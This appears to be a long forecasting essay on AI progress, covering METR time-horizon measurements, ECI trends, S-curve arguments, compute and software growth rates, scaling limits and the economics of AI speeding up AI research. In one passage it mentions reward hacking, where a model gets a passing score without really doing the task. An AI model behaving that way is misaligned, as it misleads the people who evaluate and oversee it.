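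ErnestScribbler's reworking of the human timings barely changed the doubling time. He also found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. He couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they really are, so the newest models' horizons, and therefore the growth rate, would be too low.

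The intervals around horizon estimates have become wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is nearly 16 months of progress, so the measurement is too imprecise to show whether the model is well ahead of the trend or just on it.

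The interval is so wide because few of the tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and here there were hardly any longer ones. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy" in a remark that the newsletter Understanding AI reprinted.

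On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model from Anthropic, to its chart and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Mythos was still the last model when Nguyen and Fithian analysed the chart in October, so for months anyone who extended the trend line started from a range where METR didn't trust its measurements.

### METR's November 2026 update

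Kinniment and colleagues published an update on 20 November to try to get past this limit. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 10x per year.

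Musk gives the same number, but here it is defined as applying to the length of tasks with a checkable answer, mostly in software and related fields. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months. That is close to METR's January figure for models since 2023, but the original chart showed seven months.

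The update also found that models did much worse at work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that improves models by rewarding successful attempts. The method works best when a computer can check the result straight away, and is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research question to pursue.

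These results show that measurement is getting harder for reasons other than the shortage of long tasks. A computer can grade a program in seconds, but an expert has to read a proposed evaluation to judge whether it is good. The results are also hard to extrapolate. If no model has yet produced a useful evaluation, a forecaster has no growth rate to fit and can't tell whether the first success is three months or five years away.

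Timing human experts is another bottleneck. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so a task that takes a working week requires around 160 hours of expert labour, and more if some experts fail. Checking the models' runs also takes time, because staff have to review suspicious ones for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without really doing the task.

One response is to rely on fewer, richer tests. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one demanding task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. This judgement may well be better informed than another noisy horizon estimate would have been, but it only ranks two models, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

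Evidence from workplaces also suggests caution about applying the 10x figure to other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80%-success horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with the horizons implied by the same models' ECI scores. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap is widening, which matters more here because a constant gap would not affect the growth rate. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the implied horizon. Four months is a short period, though, and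 part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into horizons.

### Did growth speed up in 2024?

The ECI is a useful second measure because it covers a broader range of tests. It has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that scores made a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and that these models then improved two to three times as fast as others. If reasoning models gain 14 points a year, other models must have been gaining about 5 to 7. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which are not reasoning models, fit this estimate well. GPT-4.5 scored 10.8 points higher than GPT-4 and was released almost two years later, which gives a gain of 5.5 points a year.

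Epoch AI tested for a change of slope, since one is easy to imagine in any noisy chart. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data from 2023 onward (the ECI data also included one earlier model, GPT-3.5), including a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that keep getting steeper. It compared the curves on their predictions because a curve with more adjustable parts will nearly always fit past data better, even when the extra parts capture only noise.

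For the time horizon, Epoch AI began with models released up to January 2024, fitted each curve to those alone, and checked how well it predicted later models. It then added the next model and repeated the test, continuing until the data ran out. The main criterion, which it chose beforehand, was the average error on models released within six months after the last one in the fit. It also reran the comparison with individual models left out, to check whether the result depended on any single model.

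The pair of separate lines gave the best predictions for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about the current rate, because several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well. These curves nearly coincide over the recent past but diverge quickly when extended. The cause of the change is also unclear, because developers began using more computing power to run each model, and more reinforcement learning to train it, in the same few months that reasoning models appeared.

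A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. This may be because developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is little data for detecting a change in trend. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

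The ECI's rise converts to 2.8 doublings of the time horizon a year, close to METR's figure of 2.79 for models since 2023. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures cover different periods and the conversion itself came from comparing ECI scores with METR's horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. On METR's enlarged task set, the best horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and much of that growth fell within this range. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the horizon overstates how much models improved in those two years, and the later acceleration was sharper than it appears on the chart.

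### The argument over an S-curve

All the curves so far go on rising. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well. They took 15 record-setting models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the same logistic function as before, and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The horizon grows fastest, in minutes per month, at the turning point halfway to the ceiling, and more slowly after that. Their best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

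By the measure Ge and colleagues used, the S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its line to logarithms, and this choice largely determines which models most affect the fit. If a curve gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 190 minutes when METR measured 173, the squared error is 289, but if it gives the first GPT-4 twice its measured 5.4 minutes, the squared error is only 29. On a logarithmic scale, the second squared error is more than 50 times the first. An S-curve fitted in minutes therefore mostly describes the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they judged every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

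METR's more basic objection to S-curves is that the early part of one looks just like an exponential. When a horizon has reached a fraction x of its ceiling, the S-curve is lower than the matching exponential by that same fraction. At 5% of the ceiling the two are 5% apart, and no time horizon is measured anywhere near that precisely. With a seven-month doubling time, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the turning point 23 months later would hardly change the early part of the curve. Data from that part therefore can't determine the ceiling, and small changes in the measurements will change the estimated ceiling enormously.

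Ge and colleagues could reply that their data no longer came from the early part of the curve, since their fit put the turning point in the past, in June 2025. Models released since then provide a test. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

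The simple S-curve, which put the ceiling at 3.4 hours, has failed. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper, and METR measured its time horizon at 4.8 hours on the original tasks, although the interval included 3.4. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours on the enlarged task set. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on that set than on the original, but raising the ceiling by 55% brings it only to 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. By November 2026 the horizon was about a working week.

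The paper also has a more careful version, in which a model's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. The first curve's turning point was in November 2024, and the second's was projected for June 2026. This version follows METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of around 6 hours by that date. Reasoning would then be halfway to its ceiling, so the horizon could do little more than double afterwards, to about 12 hours, which is less than a third of a working week. The new suite differs from the old one, but METR's previous change of tasks changed no recent model's horizon by anything close to a factor of three.

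The idea behind the second version still holds. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply each other's effects, and each follows its own S-curve with a later turning point than the one before, the combined result keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last of them levels off. Steady exponential growth can thus come from a series of breakthroughs that could end, and the chart would show little sign of that beforehand. Ge and colleagues say they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible. Their dates for the plateau were wrong, but a forecaster still needs some reason beyond the trend line to think that the next improvement is coming.

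### When one strong model looks like a faster trend

A sudden rise at the end of the chart can be just as misleading as a supposed plateau. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Extrapolating from those two points gives growth of 67x per year, a rate nobody proposes. A fitted line has a milder form of the same problem, because the first and last points affect its slope the most.

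Suppose a developer releases six models, four months apart, and the underlying trend is for the horizon to double every six months, or grow 4x per year. The sixth model is unusually large, and its horizon is four times what the trend would predict. A trend line fitted to all six has a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 7.2x per year. That one model nearly doubles the estimated annual growth multiple, though the underlying pace is unchanged.

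If the sixth model was a one-off jump, later models will start from the higher level and improve at the old rate. If it marked a real acceleration, they will follow the steeper line. The horizons predicted under these two readings are within 7% of each other after one year, so an analyst who looks only at the level can't tell which is right. After five years, the predictions differ by a factor of ten.

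In spring 2026, forecasters had to judge whether Mythos Preview reflected a gain from model size or a general acceleration in AI progress. It belonged to a new family of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus series. A developer can get a big improvement once by moving to a larger size, but can't repeat the move every few months without rapidly growing budgets. The most useful comparison would have been with Claude Opus 4.7, the next model in the smaller family. If Opus 4.7 had followed the trend of earlier Opus models while Mythos Preview stood well above it, size would have been the likely explanation. If both had been above the trend, a general acceleration would have been more plausible.

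Opus 4.7 is the model that could separate the two explanations, but METR lists it among the recent models for which it has no time horizon, so METR's chart couldn't show which is right. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, since it can't test everything. Even if METR had measured Opus 4.7, the usual rule of keeping only models that set a record would have excluded it if it scored below Mythos Preview.

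The practical remedy is to fit the line again without the newest model, and then once more within a single family. In November, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, did something similar with METR's graph of Anthropic's AECI scores, drawing separate versions for Opus models, for public models and for the largest family at each date. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points quite well. This is consistent with METR's argument against a jump on its own, but it implies less acceleration than METR's headline estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for that estimate. A slope of 1.63 is within the interval, so the two accounts don't conflict, and only further models from the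 same family can narrow the range.

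## Building a growth rate from computing power, money and software

To judge whether past growth can continue, a forecaster has to look at the inputs behind it, because a line through past results can't show this. Developers improve their models by using more computing power and by using it more efficiently, and each of these breaks down into parts with their own growth rates. If those rates multiply to roughly the measured total, the forecaster has probably not made a gross error. The breakdown also lists everything that has to keep growing for the trend to hold.

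### Multiplying the parts

The computing power that goes into a model equals the money spent on the training run times what each dollar buys, so:

growth in training compute = growth in cost per run × growth in price-performance

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported yearly growth of 3.5x in training costs and 1.49x in price-performance. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x yearly growth in training compute. Measured growth is 5x, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 4x to 6x.

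The match is less impressive because the figures cover different years. The 5x figure starts in 2020 and the 1.49x figure in 2023, while the 3.5x figure has no stated period. Price-performance also hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. An older estimate of 1.35x per year would give a product of 4.7x, which is also inside the interval. The check therefore can't distinguish 1.35x from 1.49x, though it can reveal an error of a factor of two.

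Cost growth is the least certain of the three. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that costs had grown 2.4x per year since 2016. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the most expensive known run at each date and finds a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is only 2x per year; growth of 3.5x per year would have produced a 65-fold rise. Either cost growth has slowed, or the data omit the most expensive recent runs because the leading developers now publish very little.

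The same problem affects training compute. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. It used about 5 × 10^26 calculations. On the trend of 5x a year, a developer should by then have released a model trained with 2.5 × 10^27. One may have done so without disclosing the compute. The 5x trend describes 2020 to 2025 well but is a weaker guide to what developers are doing now.

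A second way to break down training compute uses physical quantities instead of money:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × training time

For models since 2018, Epoch AI measured growth of 1.69x per year in the number of chips, 1.41x in chip speed and 1.53x in training time. Multiplying these gives growth of 3.6x per year in training compute, below the measured 4.2x. The gap comes mostly from missing data, because few models have all three figures. Among models that do, the product grew 4.3x per year.

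The two breakdowns are easy to mix up. The cost of a run already includes its length, because a developer who uses the same chips for twice as long pays about twice as much. Multiplying 3.5x for cost by 1.49x for price-performance and another 1.4x for longer runs gives 7.3x, which counts the longer runs twice. Training time is a separate factor only if "spending" means the cost of buying the chips.

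### Why training runs will stop getting longer

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, and this part has a limit that a forecaster can work out. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run of L years has to start L years before that date, with the chips and methods of the time. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g per year, the result is proportional to

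L × g^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1/ln g. With software progress of 3x and price-performance growth of 1.35x, g is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same figure from these inputs, with an interval of 6 to 14 months. Training time has grown about 1.4x per year since 2020, so it would reach the limit in about May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster software progress lowers the limit on run length. At 10x per year, the best length falls to 4.6 months, which the trend would have passed in mid-2025. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep runs short. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, said developers have a lot of work to do on a model after its main run and don't want to wait half a year to start. They thought three to six months was reasonable.

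Dividing 5x by 1.4x leaves about 3.6x per year. Sevilla and Edelman estimated a lower remainder, 2.5x to 3x, and suspected that growth had already dropped below 5x.

### How analysts estimate software progress

Software progress is much harder to measure than computing power. The ideal experiment would train an old design at today's scale and compare it with a new one, but hardly anyone will pay for that. Analysts instead work from the models that developers happened to release.

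One way to estimate software progress is to hold capability fixed. The analyst picks a level, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the requirement fell. Usually only a handful of models qualify, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year.

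The figure of 60x per year comes from this approach. It is rounded from an average of 57x across several capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median level in the same data gives 16x. At one level, the requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold per year, and without that level the average would be about 25x.

The other approach is to fit an equation such as

C = k × log₁₀ F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute, and b stands for the quality of the software. Software progress is then whatever part of the gain in capability compute doesn't explain. The table shows how much depends on k. It assumes that the best ECI score rises 14 points a year while training compute grows 5x, or 0.70 OOMs, and the values of k are only illustrations.

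| Points per tenfold compute (k) | Points a year from compute | Points a year from software | Implied software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5x per year |
| 8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11x per year |
| 6 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 43x per year |

A modest disagreement about k therefore leads to a very large one about software. Ho and colleagues had to estimate k from twelve of Meta's Llama models. Equations like this often assume that every developer has equally good software at any date, which is false. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make an estimate up to nine times too high.

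A newsletter essay from Epoch AI collects the main estimates, including one by Ho and others from 2024 and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker from 2025.

| Estimate | Central figure per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Main training run only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x | Mostly the main run |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, equation | 6x | 2x to 50x | Mostly the main run |
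| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20x | 7x to 40x | Mostly the main run |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fixed capability | 10x | 2x to 400x | Mostly the main run |
| Fixed capability, models from 2023 to 2025 | 16x (median) | None given | Mostly the main run |
| Overall guess by the same analyst | 20x | 2x to 200x | Mostly the main run |
| The essay's own best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x | All training |

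The essay describes this evidence as "pretty shoddy" and its guess as liable to change from day to day, which seems fair. Still, the estimates consistently indicate that the yearly gain is more than a few per cent and probably several-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread is noise, but the estimates also measure different things. Some of the fastest ones measure how quickly a developer can catch up with models that already exist. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it copied with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the large model, so the whole 33x saving looks like software progress. A company that is catching up does get this saving, but the leading company has no stronger model to copy. A forecast of the best available model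 therefore needs a lower growth rate than a forecast of how quickly others will match it.

The benefit of a software improvement can also depend on scale. In the experiment that compared the Transformer with the older LSTM design, the Transformer's advantage rose from 6.3x to 26x as training compute increased thirtyfold. On those two points, the advantage grows as the 0.42 power of compute. Suppose a developer switched to the Transformer once, made no other software improvements, and increased training compute 5x every year. If the relation held at larger scales, that developer would appear to make software progress of 5^0.42, or about 2x per year. If compute growth then fell to 2.5x per year, the apparent software progress would fall to about 1.5x. Epoch AI quotes a fuller version of the calculation that gives 2.23x per year. Both versions extrapolate far beyond the experiments, the fuller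 one by five orders of magnitude, so the exponent is only a rough guide. But if the effect exists at all, software progress will slow when compute growth does.

A small-scale comparison fits this account. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for about 6x of this. The other 100x, from better data, learning methods and code, is 1.9x per year. The split is a guess, and the essay is generally sceptical of estimates of fast progress. It estimates that the core learning method has improved by less than 10x in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding gains from the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it. Better data may have contributed more than better algorithms, which is one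 reason to say "software progress" rather than "algorithmic progress".

Developers also improve models after the main training run by teaching them to follow instructions and reason through problems. Individual techniques of this kind have improved models as much as 5x to 30x more training compute would, and early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10x on science and mathematics tests. But these were one-time gains, and developers don't publish enough about the compute involved for anyone to fit a yearly rate. The only yearly figure in general use, 3x, comes from Anthropic's scaling policy, where the company called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

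### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying growth rates works only if each gain appears in just one of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example from large chip clusters. Suppose a developer's chips run at 60% of their top speed. The developer buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then fix the problem and get back to 60%, which they might well record as a 1.5x improvement in software. But anyone who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a steady 60% has already included that gain, and multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice.

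New chips can cause a similar problem. A new generation may compute much faster with less precise numbers, but only after engineers adapt the training method. Price-performance figures already include the faster speed, so listing the adaptation under software would count the same gain twice. The essay suggests that errors of this kind inflate a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that software improvements were worth about 4x per year in 2025. Amodei has access to Anthropic's internal data, which the essay doesn't draw on, so this is a reason to check what the 4x includes, not proof that it is wrong.

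A calculation popular in online arguments about fast AI progress multiplies gains of 5x from training compute, 3x from algorithms and 3x from enhancements after the main training run to get 45x per year. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of 34 quadrillion.

As an estimate of effective compute, 45x isn't outlandish. The two software factors multiply to 9x, close to Epoch AI's guess of 10x for all training. The range of that guess, 2x to 50x, would put effective compute anywhere between 10x and 250x per year, so 45x has far more precision than the evidence allows. Its factors may also overlap in several places:

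- Training after the main run uses compute too. According to Sevilla and Edelman, Grok 4 was essentially Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning. Where the 5x counts that extra compute, the gains it bought don't belong in the third factor as well.
- The 3x for algorithms covers the main run only, which leaves room for a separate factor for later enhancements. Someone who updates it to 6x or 16x has switched to estimates that compare finished models and already include some of those enhancements.
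- If large runs get more out of the same algorithms, part of the 3x comes from the 5x. The product is still right while compute grows 5x, but slower compute growth would shrink both factors.
- Reasoning models do more calculation for every answer. Part of their advantage is a cost that users pay each time, and not a saving in training.

Even if the 45x figure is correct, it does not mean that models become 45 times as capable. While these inputs were growing, the rise in the best ECI score corresponded to the time horizon growing about 7x per year, so the horizon grew roughly as the square root of effective compute. If that relationship holds, a horizon 100 times longer would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute. Using 45x as the annual growth rate in a forecast of task length would make the predicted time horizon about 270 times too long after three years.

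### How long can training compute outgrow chip sales?

The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown 2.5x per year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A training run draws on all the chips installed, so the total stock matters more than one year's sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown 3.3x per year since 2022. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while because it started small. Suppose yearly sales are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6. The stock is then 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4, and its yearly growth is 3.5x, 2.8x and 2.6x. If sales keep growing 2.5x per year, the stock's growth will settle at 2.5x per year.

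If training compute kept growing 5x a year while the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5x a year, the largest run's share of that stock would double every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 40,000 H100s for a year, or 0.25% of the stock. If that share doubled every year, the largest run would need all of the world's chips by mid-2034.

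In practice the limit comes much sooner. Suppose a developer controls a tenth of the world's chips and uses half of them for a single six-month run. That run takes 2.5% of the computation the world's chips can do in a year, and a share that doubles yearly reaches 2.5% in spring 2029. A developer with 30% of the world's chips would reach its limit about a year and a half later.

Until then, training compute can outgrow the world's stock of chips in three ways. Runs can get longer, up to the limit described above. A developer can also use more of its own chips for its largest run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. Finally, leading developers can take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that start with a combined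 20% quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, and they reach about 80% within five years. If the stock grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach 100% in under three and a half years.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* multiplies 2.25x annual growth in the world's stock of computing power by 1.5x annual growth in the leading company's share, which gives 3.4x annual growth for that company. The forecast's end date of December 2027 is sensible because a share can't keep growing 1.5x per year for long.

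Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short data notes. Growth in their computing power is harder to judge because demand has raised the hourly price of renting AI chips by about 30% in 2026. At that price, four times the money buys only about three times the chip-hours.

### Money, electricity, chips and data

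The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying this 1.7x growth by price-performance growth of 1.49x gives 2.5x, the same as the growth in newly sold computing power. To speed up chip sales, these companies would have to increase spending even faster. AI capital spending was already on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter, five of the biggest spenders would be spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Beyond that point, they would need savings, loans or outside investors.

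Suppose AI capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027. Growing the world's computing power 4x per year would then require spending to rise 2.7x per year, reaching about $19 trillion in 2030, or nearly a fifth of current world output. If spending grew 70% per year instead, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, which is large but conceivable if AI revenue keeps climbing. The cost of a single training run would become a problem at around the same time. A run that costs $500 million in 2026 would cost $75 billion in 2030 if the cost grew 3.5x per year, and more than $900 billion in 2032.

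Epoch AI expects electricity to be the first physical limit that developers reach. The power needed for a frontier training run has more than doubled every year. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI project that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, while today's biggest data centres are close to one. A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, so nearly all the sites that will open before the end of 2028 are already under way. Forecasters can therefore check construction plans for the next two years instead of extrapolating.

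Data center plans suggest slower growth. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x per year. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) did not expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027, and expected the record to return to the trend around the end of that year. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be growth of only 2.2x per year. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, but this requires very fast connections between them.

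Epoch AI found that shortages of advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit, and of the fast memory itself limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. Capacity to make the processors was not the constraint. Makers can expand packaging and memory production, but this takes time because it requires new factories and equipment.

Data may run short at about the same time as money. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that developers will use up the supply of natural text around the end of the decade, just as growth in training compute becomes three to four times slower than it is now. If compute now grows 5x per year, that slowdown, measured on a logarithmic scale, would reduce growth to 1.5x to 1.7x per year. The six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years to repeat. Whether capability growth slows as much depends on reasoning training and model-generated data.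 The essay argues that reasoning training probably creates little new ability. The gains since 2024 weaken that argument, though most of them are on tasks with checkable answers.

### What is feasible by 2030, and afterwards

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* weighs these limits together and concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 calculations will probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's run. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so reaching that size by the end of 2030 would take growth of 3x per year, which is slower than the trend of 5x. At 5x, developers would reach it in spring 2029. Sevilla and Edelman expected a run of 10^29 calculations by the end of the decade, which would take growth of 2.6x per year.

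Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, concluding that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably keep growing exponentially to 2030. The two positions are compatible, since growth can stay exponential at a lower rate. The report lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research as the most likely reasons growth would depart from the trend.

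After 2030, developers would need new power plants and much better links between distant data centres. They would also face delays within each training run, because each step has to wait for the last and adding chips doesn't remove the time signals take to travel between them. Epoch AI estimates that these delays would cap runs on current equipment at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 calculations. If training runs grew 3x per year from 2 × 10^29 calculations at the end of 2030, they would reach the lower figure in mid-2033 and the higher one in 2036.

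Money looks like the tighter limit. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that compute can't keep growing at its recent pace unless AI greatly accelerates the economy, but it doesn't predict that progress will stop. If spending levelled off, companies would still add chips to their stock, chips would still improve, and researchers could still train better models with the same amount of compute.

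### A rate for each period

These limits arrive at different times, so a single growth rate for the next ten years would be hard to defend. The schedule below uses a separate rate for training compute in each period. Software progress starts at 5x per year, the rate assumed when compute grows at its old pace. This is between the 3x for the main run alone and the 10x guess for all training. It is in the lower half of that range because the forecast covers the leading models, whose developers have no better models to copy. As compute growth slows, the software rate falls according to the 0.42 exponent from the Transformer experiment.

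| Period | Training compute | Software progress | Effective compute | Reason for the compute rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to mid-2025 | 5x | 5x | 25x | Measured |
| Mid-2025 to 2027 | 3.5x | 4.3x | 15x | Runs stop getting longer, but leading developers still gain share |
| 2028 to 2030 | 2.5x | 3.7x | 9x | Shares stop rising, so compute grows only as fast as new chip sales |
| From 2031 | 1.5x | 3x | 4.5x | Spending levels off, which leaves price-performance |

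Starting from Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the growth rates in the compute column give 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030, just within what Epoch AI considers feasible. Growth of 4x a year until the end of 2027 would have exceeded that limit.

Converting the schedule into capability requires assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute will keep adding about 10 ECI points. That figure comes from the period when effective compute grew 25x a year, or 1.4 OOMs, and ECI scores rose about 14 points a year. Under this assumption, the best ECI score rises about 12 points a year until the end of 2027, 10 a year until 2030 and 6.5 a year after that. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, it grows about 5x, 3.8x and 2.5x per year in those three periods.

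METR's latest measurement, a doubling every 3.6 months or 10x per year, is well above the first of those rates. New tasks in METR's suite may explain some of the difference. AI's help with research may explain more of it. The schedule leaves that help out, and including it would raise the figures in the software column.

Because the growth rates fall, training compute in this schedule grows about 620-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036. At a constant 5x a year, it would grow 9.8 million-fold.

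Writing down the reasons for the growth rates makes it clear when to change them. If chip sales grow much faster than 2.5x once Nvidia's new generation ships in volume, the rate for 2028 to 2030 is too low. If the cloud companies cut their capital spending in 2027, the last period should start early, allowing for the two years' worth of data centres already under construction. An announcement of a twelve-month training run would undermine the reason for dropping from 5x.

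## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The schedule for 2027 to 2036 could be much too low because it doesn't account for AI systems now doing part of the work of improving AI. Better models help researchers find better training methods, which produce better models. This loop could speed up progress repeatedly or only once, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### The number that decides the outcome

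Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A simplified version is

growth rate of A = k × R / A^(1/r)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves. R is the amount of research under way, and k is a constant. Dividing by A^(1/r) accounts for easy ideas running out, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

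With a fixed team of people, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows whatever r is. Developers have avoided this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do about twice as much research, so R rises in step with A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(1 − 1/r)

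If r is above one, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below one, the growth rate falls, even though AI is doing more and more research. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | Time to reach 32x | Time to reach 1,024x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 20 months | 4.9 years | 27 years |
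| 1 | Same length | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 2.7 months | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |
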